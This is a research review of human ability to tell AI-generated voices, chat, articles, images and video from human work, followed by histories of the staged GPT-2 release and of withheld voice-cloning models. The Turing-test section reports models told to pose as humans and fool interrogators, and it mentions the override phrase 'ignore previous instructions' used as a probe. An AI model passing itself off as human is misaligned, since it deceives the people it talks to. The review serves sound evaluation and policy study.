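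The figures don't support that conclusion. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, listeners who had only become more suspicious would have caught more fakes, about 80% of them. They caught 71%, so their sensitivity (d′) fell from roughly 1.2 to 0.9. They seem to have become both more suspicious and worse at telling real from fake.

The extra wariness in the 2026 game may not reflect a change in society either. Lavan and colleagues played the same human recordings to two groups of listeners. The group that heard them among invented AI voices labelled 81% of them human, while the group that heard them among voice clones labelled only 62% human. Convincing fakes in a test evidently make people doubt the real clips beside them. The 2026 game had more convincing fakes than the 2021 one, and its real clips were different too.

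Players saw the correct answer after each round, but their accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, and it stopped improving at around 20 rounds. People who rated themselves experts in information technology did about four points better than everyone else. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, at 61%.

### Text

Conversation lets people probe whether they are talking to a machine. Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with undergraduates and Prolific workers. They told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also adopt the persona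 of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran 396 games lasting 15 minutes each.

| System | Persona | Length of game | Interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
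| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | – | 15 minutes | 17% |

A score of 73% is well above the 50% expected if interrogators could not tell GPT-4.5 from real people. They perceived a difference but mistook the model for the person, which is more worrying for deception than a score of 50% would be. Jones and Bergen explain the result by arguing that the test measures how well each partner fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which real people do not always fit.

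Llama's result is less certain. Against undergraduates it won 45% of 108 games. That is not significantly below half, but interrogators' true accuracy could still be above 60%. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every system, possibly because they could ask about campus life and shared slang.

The persona mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o had a persona in the experiment that produced the 77% result for ChatGPT's text mentioned earlier, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites. Each interrogator in that experiment talked to one partner at a time, with no real person for comparison. In Jones and Bergen's three-party game, where GPT-4o had no persona and interrogators could compare it with a real person, it did no better than ELIZA.

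Interrogators still could not reliably identify the models when the game was three times as long. Among Prolific workers, Llama's success rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a replication, reports that a language model passed the Turing test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With the undecided games excluded, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%, so Finnish judges could still be considerably better than guessing.

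Articles give readers more evidence than chat does, and some readers are very good at using it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to label 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. On an initial set of 60 articles, four people who did not use chatbots for writing labeled 57% of the generated articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. On the same set, five people who often used chatbots for writing identified 93% of the generated articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong once.

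The five readers had no training or feedback. They looked for words common in AI writing, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", stock sentence patterns and vaguely optimistic endings. As a group, they could still identify the AI articles when these were reworded or when the model was told how to sound more human. But one of the five spotted only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 that the researchers had disguised. So a model that writes differently can fool a reader who relies on too few clues, and current models write differently from those of 2024.

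Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that frequent chatbot users were no better at picking out the person. The two findings are consistent if experienced users recognise the models' default prose style. There is plenty of that style to notice in an article of several hundred words, but much less when a model adopts a persona that writes short messages in slang.

The evidence on ordinary readers is weaker than it first appears. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 participants could not tell machine-written news from human-written news, but about 98% of the items were machine-written, so the comparison depends on very few human texts. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It states that every participant judged at least five items, which would give over 5,000 judgments, but it reports 2,318. The four non-experts tested by Russell and colleagues gave a similar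 result, but that is a small sample.

### Images and video

In the largest of the recent image studies, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each, drawn from a pool of 70 photographs, 70 images by ChatGPT-4o and 70 by Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyzes the data and shows that people were about equally accurate on real and generated portraits, and more accurate on Imagen 3's portraits (89%) than on ChatGPT-4o's (80%). Participants who said they had looked at texture, or for a painting-like appearance, tended to score higher.

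Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found accuracy of only 54% among 165 people. Pavão deliberately chose 120 difficult images, including carefully selected output from the image generator Midjourney, whereas Kim and Kim wanted a snapshot of what leading models produced in July 2025. The studies also used different generators, but selection probably explains much of the gap in accuracy. Someone making a fake profile can be just as selective, so Pavão's figure may be more relevant to fake profiles.

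Newer generators are not always harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) summarises older research on synthetic faces in which participants often did no better than chance, well below the 85% that Kim and Kim found with far newer models. This may be because the older generators specialised in faces, while general-purpose ones had a recognisable look in 2025. That look may not last, since the *International AI Safety Report* shows images from the same prompt improving a great deal across successive models up to November 2025.

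The main findings on video are older and more mixed. In earlier work that Barrington and colleagues review, people were sometimes only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking, but reached 80% or more with fabricated political speeches in a 2024 study. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that people in the political study did worse with transcripts alone than with sound or video. Fakes with a synthetic voice were harder to recognise than fakes voiced by an actor. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that combinations of video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone. A fake that combines several of these has more places for a mistake, and viewers already know how a famous politician talks. But these experiments used technology from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether people can recognise clips from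 2026 generators.

### Has a "people cannot tell" trigger been met?

The table puts the main real-or-fake results on one scale, where 50% is chance, using balanced accuracy for the single-item tests.

| Material | Judges | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up sentences, clones against real voices (Lavan and colleagues) | UK adults | 51% |
| Short clips, clones against real voices (Barrington and colleagues) | Prolific workers | 64% |
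| Chat with GPT-4.5, persona (Jones and Bergen) | Students and Prolific workers | 27% |
| Chat with GPT-4.5, no persona (Jones and Bergen) | Students and Prolific workers | 64% |
| Articles (Russell and colleagues) | Four people who don't use chatbots to write | 52% |
| Articles (Russell and colleagues) | Five people who often do | 94% |
| Hand-picked difficult images (Pavão) | Web users | 54% |
| Portraits from July 2025 (Kim and Kim) | Web users | 85% |

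A trigger worded as "people cannot tell" has been met for short, tidy clips of cloned speech and for typed chats of up to 15 minutes with a model that has been told how to behave. It has probably been met for ordinary readers of articles, and nearly met for selected images. In these studies it was not met for spontaneous speech, typical portraits or readers who know how chatbots write. These negative results are less secure than the positive ones because every system in the table has since been superseded. A model that fooled people in 2025 can presumably still fool most of them, but newer models may also fool people where older ones did not.

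A release trigger based on whether people can tell a model from a human has to specify how the developer prompts the model. A developer testing GPT-4.5 would have concluded that people could tell, unless the prompt included a paragraph of instructions giving the model a persona. The trigger also has to cover scores below chance. A rule that applied only when accuracy was within five points of 50% would miss GPT-4.5 with a persona, because people mistook it for a human so often that their accuracy fell below that range.

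Average accuracy can also hide the people most at risk. In Kim and Kim's study, accuracy among phone users fell by about 0.6 points per year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among computer users, it fell by about nine points over the same span. A portrait generator could be far from the threshold for the average participant but much closer to it for an older person using a phone, who may be the kind of person a romance scammer targets.

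## How did tests on readers shape the staged release of GPT-2?

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and released it in four sizes over nine months of 2019. The larger versions have more parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns, and write more coherently. All four are tiny and write poorly by current standards, but the case still matters because OpenAI explained its reasons at each step and twice cited what readers thought of the output.

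| 2019 | Version released | Evidence from readers | Other reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (124M) | None | The full model might produce fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam |
| May | 355M | None | Less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774M | 72% found a GPT-2 article credible, against 83% for a real one | Other groups had replicated GPT-2, and OpenAI had found useful applications but no malicious use |
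| November | 1.5 billion (1.5B), the full model | Credibility of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for 774M | No strong evidence of misuse, and researchers could use the model to study detection |

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had no reader study when it first withheld the full GPT-2 model. Its February 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, relied on samples that staff had chosen by hand and thought close to human quality. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable. The company worried that models like this would make deceptive text cheap to produce in bulk. It withheld the training data and training code as well, but admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that fewer organisations would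 do so at first, leaving time for discussion.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that OpenAI adopted the "staged release", a plan to publish the model in steps, only in May, when it published the 355M version. It also began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners. OpenAI's reasons for the May decision included how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others would replicate it, and how much demand there was for good uses. So OpenAI was already considering how human the output sounded, but it relied only on its own impression. The developer Adam King soon put the public versions on a website where anyone could try them.

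In August, OpenAI wrote that the research on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but the same post announced the release of the 774M version, which was more than twice the size of the last one. OpenAI held back only the 1.5B version, which it planned to publish within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M version changed its mind.

OpenAI kept to its plan and published the full GPT-2 model in November. It said the reader scores had made it "more inclined to release" because the gain in credibility over the 774M version seemed low.

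### What the readers were rating

Both sets of figures come from work by Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain. Their later paper with Miles Brundage of OpenAI, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), reports in full three experiments that used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

The August figures are from an early stage of the first experiment, which Kreps and McCain described in *Not Your Father's Bots*, a Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla. They took the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had GPT-2 continue them 20 times, and kept the three most convincing continuations. About 500 people then read the two real paragraphs, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the real story. Of those who read the real story, 83% found it credible,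 compared with 58% to 72% for the generated versions.

OpenAI summarised this as people finding GPT-2's samples almost as convincing as real articles from the New York Times. That is generous to GPT-2, because the test used only one real article, and 72% was the score of the best of three texts that the researchers had already picked from 20. The three must have averaged between about 63% and 67%, which is 16 to 20 points below the Times. The best text scored 11 points below the real story, but with roughly 125 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. MIT Technology Review stretched the finding further by reporting that readers "on average" believed GPT-2's output to be genuine news nearly as often as the Times, although the survey asked only whether the story was credible.

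Even 58% looks surprisingly high given the three texts, which the study's *Appendix* (2020) prints. One has a diplomat discussing "legitimate game-show celebrations" in connection with a nuclear test. Another quotes the chairman of a nonexistent congressional committee, and the third says that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, "is the initials of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's father". The researchers cite the nonexistent committee and the DPRK error as examples of mistakes that led them to reject a story, yet both appear in the stories they list as shown to readers.

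Readers may have skimmed, or the genuine opening may have been what mostly convinced them. No group read only the two real paragraphs, which would have helped to settle this. Kreps and McCain write in a later Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that readers can spot mistakes of grammar or fact in generated text and still conclude that the story is authentic.

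Why readers find the text credible matters to a developer deciding whether to hold a model back, though it hardly matters to a propagandist. Kreps and McCain had in mind a campaign in which a person writes a false opening and GPT-2 pads it out. If the human-written opening makes the text credible, the model mainly saves the propagandist the labour of writing the rest, and withholding it mainly slows the propagandist down.

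A more basic problem with using the 72% as a reason for caution in August is that Kreps and McCain had tested the public version of GPT-2, which by then was the 355M model. Their result gave reason to expect that a larger model would be at least as convincing, but they had not tested one.

OpenAI had given the researchers early access to the larger models, and they tested those too. They showed selected stories from the 774M and 1.5B versions to about 100 people each. The dates in the appendix conflict, but under either timetable people were reading 1.5B stories by 10 August. Kreps and colleagues later summarised the whole first experiment: readers found text from the smallest of the three models much less credible than the Times piece, while text from the two larger ones was equally credible and in one case more so. The evidence about the models OpenAI was still withholding that summer was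 therefore more worrying than the figure it quoted.

The second experiment tested whether such stories change minds. In September 2019, 1,506 people each read one article about a caravan of migrants heading for the American border. Some got a real article from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News. Others got a version that the 1.5B model had written from the real article's first sentence, with or without a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated material. The researchers again chose the best of 20 outputs. People tended to believe the story that suited their politics. The warning reduced belief in some groups. For example, both Republicans and Democrats found the generated Huffington Post story less credible when it carried the warning.

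None of the stories, real or generated, changed readers' attitudes to immigration. This is better evidence that a single news article rarely changes anyone's mind than that GPT-2 writes ineffective propaganda. The result also doesn't account for the effects of repetition, or for what Kreps and McCain consider a serious possibility, that there will be so much noise that people stop listening. Still, it is directly relevant to whether deceiving readers leads to harm, and OpenAI did not mention it when it announced the final release.

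In the third experiment, the stories were no longer hand-picked. OpenAI and the researchers generated 300 stories with each of the three model sizes and used a short program to remove advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences, but they left the bad stories in. In mid-October, about 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how credible, believable, accurate and clear it was. In November, OpenAI published scores of 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for 774M and 6.91 for 1.5B. These scores appear to come from this experiment, since the timing and design match.

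OpenAI had close ties to this research. It provided access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement, it employed Brundage, and Kreps and McCain wrote the section on human perception in OpenAI's report on the release. Kreps and colleagues disclosed the agreement and Brundage's job, noted that Kreps had paid for the research personally, and made their data public. But OpenAI still decided both how to release the model and who could test it beforehand. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral board choose who gets access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it if they share unflattering results.

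### More cautious in August, more inclined to release in November

OpenAI's two statements are consistent because they rest on different comparisons. In August, it was reacting to the fact that generated articles had come fairly close to a real one. In November, it was reacting to the small difference, 0.19 points, between the largest public model and the one it still held. The withheld model was the most convincing of all, but OpenAI felt more inclined to release it because it added little to what was already public.

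It made sense to consider the marginal risk, meaning the risk the larger model added, because the 774M weights were already public. The third experiment was well suited to measuring the difference between the models. A larger model might help a propagandist by producing usable stories more often, even if its best stories were no better. Because nobody had removed the failures, a more reliable model should have earned a higher average.

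But the increment was small partly because OpenAI had already released the 774M version, about two months before the October survey. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than that version and 0.84 points higher than the 355M model, the largest public version until August. Most of the 0.84-point gain, 0.65 points, came with the 774M version. OpenAI called the full model's score significantly higher than the 355M model's and only marginally higher than the 774M model's. A developer that released enough intermediate sizes would never see an increase in reader scores large enough to justify stopping.

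Improvements would also tend to get smaller as generated text approaches the credibility of real news, because there is less room to improve. The third experiment had no real articles for comparison, so it is unclear how close 6.91 was to the score real news would have received. The first experiment suggests it may have been close, at least for selected stories, since those from both larger models already matched the Times. If so, the 0.19 increase was small because most of the feared change had already happened. That would still be a concern about the models as a group, though it is a reason to think that withholding the last one was pointless.

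The 0.19 gap is imprecise too. A statistical comparison in the appendix found no significant difference between the scores for 774M and 1.5B (p = 0.956), but that alone does not show they are equivalent. The spread of answers in the appendix implies that individual scores typically varied by about two points. With about 200 readers per model, the true gap could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about 0.6, which is nearly as large as the step from 355M to 774M.

 

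OpenAI never said how large a gap it would still count as low, or what score would have made it delay. A jump of a full point might well have caused a delay, but nobody outside the company can tell. The phrase "more inclined" means only that the readers' scores had some influence on a decision that other evidence also supported.

### Replication, detection and misuse

Replication by other groups probably influenced the release of GPT-2 more than the tests on readers did. OpenAI had expected replication from the start. In May it judged that many groups could train something like the 355M model, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That summer the chip company Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding. By November other developers had released larger models as well. OpenAI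 said it had kept to its timetable anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. If equally capable models were already available, withholding GPT-2 for longer would have protected few people, regardless of how readers had scored it.

The evidence on detection was discouraging, but it did not delay the release. In August OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and its research suggested that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of text from the full model. OpenAI considered this too low for the detector to work alone, and expected detection to get harder as models grew. It published the detector with the model, accepting that this would also help people evade it.

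OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. Anyone with the weights can do this kind of training, but credibility scores could not capture the risk because the readers in Kreps's experiments read only text from the standard model. A version tuned for a particular audience might have been more persuasive to that audience, or might have gained more from the larger size. OpenAI reported the finding alongside its decision to release, but did not explain how it had weighed the finding in that decision.

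OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had seen no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases of it. This was encouraging, though the 774M version had been public for less than three months and the full model had not yet been released. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The delays gave researchers time to study the models. Kreps and her co-authors ran all three experiments between July and October, and without the pause their comparison between model sizes would have come after the release decision. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so three months between release steps is towards the short end of that range.

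### The charge of hype, and the case for releasing Grover

Critics objected as soon as OpenAI announced its decision in February. Packt Hub collected some of their posts. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, writing, "You hype it up like it has never been done before." Eric Jang disagreed, arguing that the caution would be worthwhile even if it only got researchers to discuss malicious uses.

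Opinion on the staged release was still divided in August, when MIT Technology Review sought comment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had not been very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, responded to such doubts by arguing that if researchers eventually build artificial general intelligence, they will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody has to create the first ones.

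The charge of hype is partly fair for the February decision, which OpenAI based on hand-picked samples without testing readers. It is less fair for the later steps, when OpenAI published awkward evidence along with its reasons. Clark's defence is reasonable, but it would justify a staged release of almost any model, including a harmless one, so it isn't evidence that GPT-2 in particular was dangerous enough to withhold.

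The developers of Grover, a rival model, built their release policy around the more concrete complaint that secrecy hindered research. Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, came in the same sizes as GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. It generates a whole news article, including the headline and the author's name, in the style of a chosen website. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had Mechanical Turk workers rate the trustworthiness of 100 articles of each kind on a three-point scale. Grover's ordinary news scored below human-written news. But when Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their average score rose from 2.19 to 2.42.

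OpenAI cited this result in August as another reason for caution. Zellers and colleagues instead favoured release, because Grover outperformed other models at detecting its own writing. After training on 5,000 generated articles, it could tell Grover's writing from human writing with 92% accuracy, while the best detectors built from other models reached 73%. Zellers and colleagues argued that if the best defence against a generator is the generator itself, keeping it secret deprives defenders of that tool. They had at first held back the larger versions, as OpenAI had, but planned to make Grover public. *Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019) also outlined a process for later cases, in which outsiders would study code from a smaller model and reviewers would vote on releasing the trained ones.

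The 92% figure is close to a best case because the detector started from a slightly earlier copy of the model that wrote the articles, and a propagandist could alter the generator or its settings. OpenAI's results also cast doubt on the claim that defenders need the generator. Its 95% detector started from RoBERTa, a different and much smaller language model, and learned from examples of GPT-2's output. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two tests used different texts, but they suggest that defenders can build a fairly accurate detector without the generator, by training on samples of its output. OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each version and setting in May, while the full model was still private. Other developers worried about misuse can also publish samples without releasing the weights.

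OpenAI nonetheless came to accept part of the Grover argument. When it published the 1.5B weights, it said one purpose was to help people detect GPT-2's output.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, came much closer than GPT-2 to producing text that readers could not distinguish from human writing. In OpenAI's own test, people shown its news articles correctly judged whether a machine had written them only about 52% of the time.

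This time OpenAI offered the model as a hosted service and kept the weights, whereas it had published the weights of every version of GPT-2 and could not take them back. Even if tests showed that readers could hardly tell the model's text from human writing, OpenAI no longer had to choose between publishing the weights and keeping the model from the public.

Later research also made the GPT-2 persuasion result less reassuring. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that survey respondents changed their positions on sanctions against China after reading five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and people selected. According to Michigan Public (2023), researchers at Stanford and Georgetown used a predecessor of ChatGPT to write stories that swayed American readers almost as much as real Russian and Iranian propaganda. These texts were written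 to persuade, whereas the GPT-2 stories imitated ordinary news reports, which may explain much of the difference.

Fluent text may also help propagandists in ways that reader tests don't measure. *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* describes an operation that invented journalists, gave them AI-generated faces and hired real American writers to produce original articles. Some of those writers later revealed in interviews how the operation worked. A campaign that generates its articles with a language model has no hired writers who could expose it, whether or not the model writes as well as people do.

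Hosting a model instead of publishing its weights protects the public only while no comparable model can be downloaded, and for text that did not last. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which often passed for the human in the Turing test described earlier. With a model like that available, the two kinds of reasoning OpenAI used in 2019 help little in deciding whether to release the next one. If OpenAI considered how convincing a model's text is, as it did in August, it would have reason for caution about nearly every capable text model, including those already public. If it considered only the improvement over the previous model, as it did in November, it would have reason for caution about hardly any, because a new model can fool only slightly more readers than the last.

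## Which voice models were withheld for sounding human, and what happened next?

Developers have withheld lifelike speech models several times since 2019, but none publicly based any of the six decisions below on a listening test. In most cases, developers mainly worried that the model could copy a particular person's voice. That ability became more widely available anyway, sometimes through the same developer.

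| Model | What the developer held back | Stated reason | Evidence about how it sounded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessa's Joe Rogan clone, May 2019 | Model, code and data | Scams, harassment, impersonation | A public quiz with eight clips | Dessa published a detector in September, and others cloned Rogan later |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, March 2024 | Copying of chosen voices, except by selected partners | Misuse, especially in an election year | Samples | Custom voices for eligible customers, with recorded consent |
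| Microsoft's VALL-E 2, June 2024 | The model | No explicit reason, but a warning about impersonation | Ratings by 20 listeners | No public access, but Microsoft opened another speech model in 2025 |
| Kyutai TTS, July 2025 | The component that copies a voice | Preventing abuse | Similarity scores from software | A smaller model that copies voices, in January 2026 |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice, September 2025 | Code that had been public for 11 days | Uses at odds with its stated intent | Listener ratings against rival systems | Copies stayed online, and a later model lacked the copying component |
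| Block's Dessa, October 2026 | The model, except for some safety researchers | Finding unanticipated risks | Selected recordings | No public release date as of late October |

### Dessa's Joe Rogan clone

In May 2019 Dessa, a startup in Toronto, posted a recording in which the podcaster Joe Rogan seemed to say he wanted to form a chimpanzee hockey team and was trapped in a robot. Dessa had trained its system, RealTalk, on recordings of Rogan and used it to generate the speech from typed text. The engineers said that with enough data they could copy anyone's voice. According to Vice's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds So Real It’s Scary*, they declined to release the model, source code or data at that point, but promised a technical overview within days.

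Dessa worried about scam calls, harassment, fake statements by politicians, and callers who pose as relatives to get money or personal information. It also thought someone would inevitably build this technology. HotHardware's *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI* describes Dessa's approach as telling the public first and then seeing where the discussion went. Three months earlier, OpenAI had given similar reasons for withholding GPT-2.

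The evidence that the clone sounded human was mostly listeners' impressions. Axios called it "nearly true to life" and contrasted it with a robotic imitation of Ellen DeGeneres from the month before. Dessa put a quiz online in which visitors heard eight clips and decided which were really Rogan. The quiz appeared with the announcement, so visitors' answers cannot have influenced the decision to withhold the model.

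Of three reporters who described their results, HotHardware's got six right, Vice's got seven, and Gizmodo's got "a failing grade" despite having listened to a lot of Rogan over the years. A person who guessed would get at least six right about 14% of the time and at least seven about 4%. Three scores are weak evidence, but they suggest that some attentive listeners could tell the clone from the real Rogan, so the clone might well have failed a proper test of indistinguishability.

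The decision could still have been right. HotHardware's reporter replayed several clips before answering, and thought the flaws were noticeable mainly because real and fake clips were presented side by side. Someone who heard a single clip on social media would have been much easier to fool. But the case shows that a developer can be worried by a voice that would have been judged safe in a formal test.

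In September Dessa released a free detector for synthetic speech. In Axios' *Revenge of the deepfake detectives*, co-founder Ragavan Thurairatnam explained that the company felt a responsibility to provide an antidote. He acknowledged that a determined forger could use the detector to make fakes that evade it, but thought the benefits outweighed this risk. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the State University of New York at Albany, suspected that such code would probably be more useful to people building better generators. Dessa also stood to gain, since setting up the detector required downloading the company's own software platform.

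Dessa published a detector but withheld the generator, which was nearly the opposite of what Grover's developers did the same year.

Dessa withheld RealTalk, but others could still clone Rogan's voice. Play.ht, a startup in Dubai, later produced a podcast episode in which a synthetic Rogan interviewed a synthetic Steve Jobs. *All Synthetic, All the Time* describes Dessa's clips as "the first of a parade of fake celebrity voices".

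Voice cloning also came to need far less recorded speech. Rogan was an easy target in 2019 because he had released about 1,300 podcast episodes, most of them two to three hours long. Vice mentions that a similar imitation of the psychologist Jordan Peterson took at least six hours of recordings, although some programs already needed only a few minutes. By 2024 OpenAI could clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech, and Microsoft from three. Cloning had mainly threatened broadcasters, so this change exposed almost anyone who had posted a video or left a voicemail.

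### VALL-E 2 and the parity test

Microsoft's VALL-E 2 is the closest pairing of a strong result from listeners with a closed model. In June 2024, its developers published a paper and samples but not the model. On its *VALL-E Family* page, Microsoft claims human parity and shortly afterward says it has no plans to put the model into a product or expand public access.

For the listening test, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 native speakers of American English through crowdsourcing. The voices came from 40 speakers in LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings and 60 in VCTK, which covers a wide range of accents. Listeners rated how closely each clip matched a sample of the speaker's voice, from 1 to 5, and how natural the synthetic speech sounded compared with a real recording, from −3 to +3. The table shows the results for the main version of the model.

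| Recordings | Real speech, similarity | VALL-E 2, similarity | VALL-E 2, naturalness compared with real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 4.13 | 4.61 | +0.03 |
| VCTK, 3-second sample | 4.47 | 4.42 | +0.21 |
| VCTK, 5-second sample | 4.53 | 4.28 | +0.08 |
| VCTK, 10-second sample | 4.74 | 3.95 | +0.12 |

Parity meant beating real recordings on all three of the paper's measures. VALL-E 2 did this on LibriSpeech but not on VCTK, where it never beat the real speakers on similarity, though the paper claims parity on both. A faster version matched the real speakers' similarity score of 4.47 when given three-second samples, but scored below them with longer samples. LibriSpeech was also the easier test because the model's training data came from the same audiobook project.

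Even the LibriSpeech result is less impressive than it looks. Listeners rated VALL-E 2's clones as more similar to the speaker (4.61) than real recordings of that speaker (4.13), probably because VALL-E 2 imitates everything about the sample, including the mood and the room, while a real person sounds a little different in the next recording. Tang and Groh's listeners made the same kind of mistake when they took two real recordings of one person for two people. Speaker-recognition software ranked the clips the other way round, scoring real recordings 0.78 for similarity and VALL-E 2's clones 0.64.

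The original VALL-E's scores help show how demanding the test was. It too scored above real speech for similarity on LibriSpeech (4.45) and for naturalness on VCTK (between +0.03 and +0.14), but nobody claimed that it had reached parity. VALL-E 2 mainly improved naturalness on LibriSpeech, from −0.27 to +0.03. The VALL-E 2 paper gives no margin of error for these naturalness scores, sets no margin for equivalence, and reports no test in which listeners had to say whether a clip was real.

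The parity result is therefore good evidence of high-quality speech but fairly weak evidence that people could not tell it from a recording. Microsoft did not claim otherwise. It called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and said that a real-world version should include a way to confirm that speakers approve the use of their voices, as well as a detector for synthetic speech. The risk of impersonation may explain why Microsoft withheld the model, but the research group may also have had no product in mind.

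Tools with similar abilities were soon on sale or free to download. By 2025 ElevenLabs was selling the instant cloning service that Barrington and colleagues tested, and Microsoft released a different speech model, VibeVoice, as a free download 14 months after the VALL-E 2 paper.

### Voice Engine and the move to recorded consent

OpenAI had been using Voice Engine for months before it announced that it would not release the model widely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company developed the model in late 2022, used it to give ChatGPT a voice in September 2023, and offered developers six preset voices that November. Professional actors provided the samples for the presets. The public could therefore already hear how human Voice Engine sounded. In March 2024, OpenAI withheld only the ability to make it speak in a voice the customer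 chose.

Edwards (2024) reports in the Wired article *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet* that OpenAI had planned to let developers sign up for a pilot that month, but scaled the plan back after thinking more about the ethics. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gives misuse as the reason and says the risks were especially prominent in an election year. OpenAI said a small model could create "emotive and realistic voices" from one 15-second sample. It published audio examples to support this, but no listening test with them.

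OpenAI did give a small group of partners access to the model. Partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voices were artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

Voice Engine needed only a short speech sample, which made it both dangerous and useful. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They worked from a video she had recorded for a school project, which would have been too short for a system that needed six hours of speech.

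OpenAI also said any broad release should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. These measures concern who can copy a voice and how well society can cope. OpenAI did not suggest that its decision to release the model depended on whether listeners could tell a generated voice from a real one.

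OpenAI's later decisions fit that reading. In June 2024 it limited GPT-4o, a newer model that produces speech directly, to preset voices. By December 2025 it was widening access to custom voices. Salama (2025) announced for OpenAI in *Updates for developers building with voice* that the latest models made custom voices sound more natural and more faithful to the original sample. If realism had been the trigger, OpenAI should have tightened access as the clones became more convincing.

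OpenAI still offers custom voices made from recordings only to eligible customers, who have to contact its sales team. Each organisation can create at most 20. OpenAI requires a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, which fails if they depart from the script, and a sample of the voice to copy, which is rejected if the speaker doesn't match. These checks meet the first of the two conditions OpenAI set in 2024. Its developer guide doesn't mention the second, a no-go list, though OpenAI may run one without advertising it.

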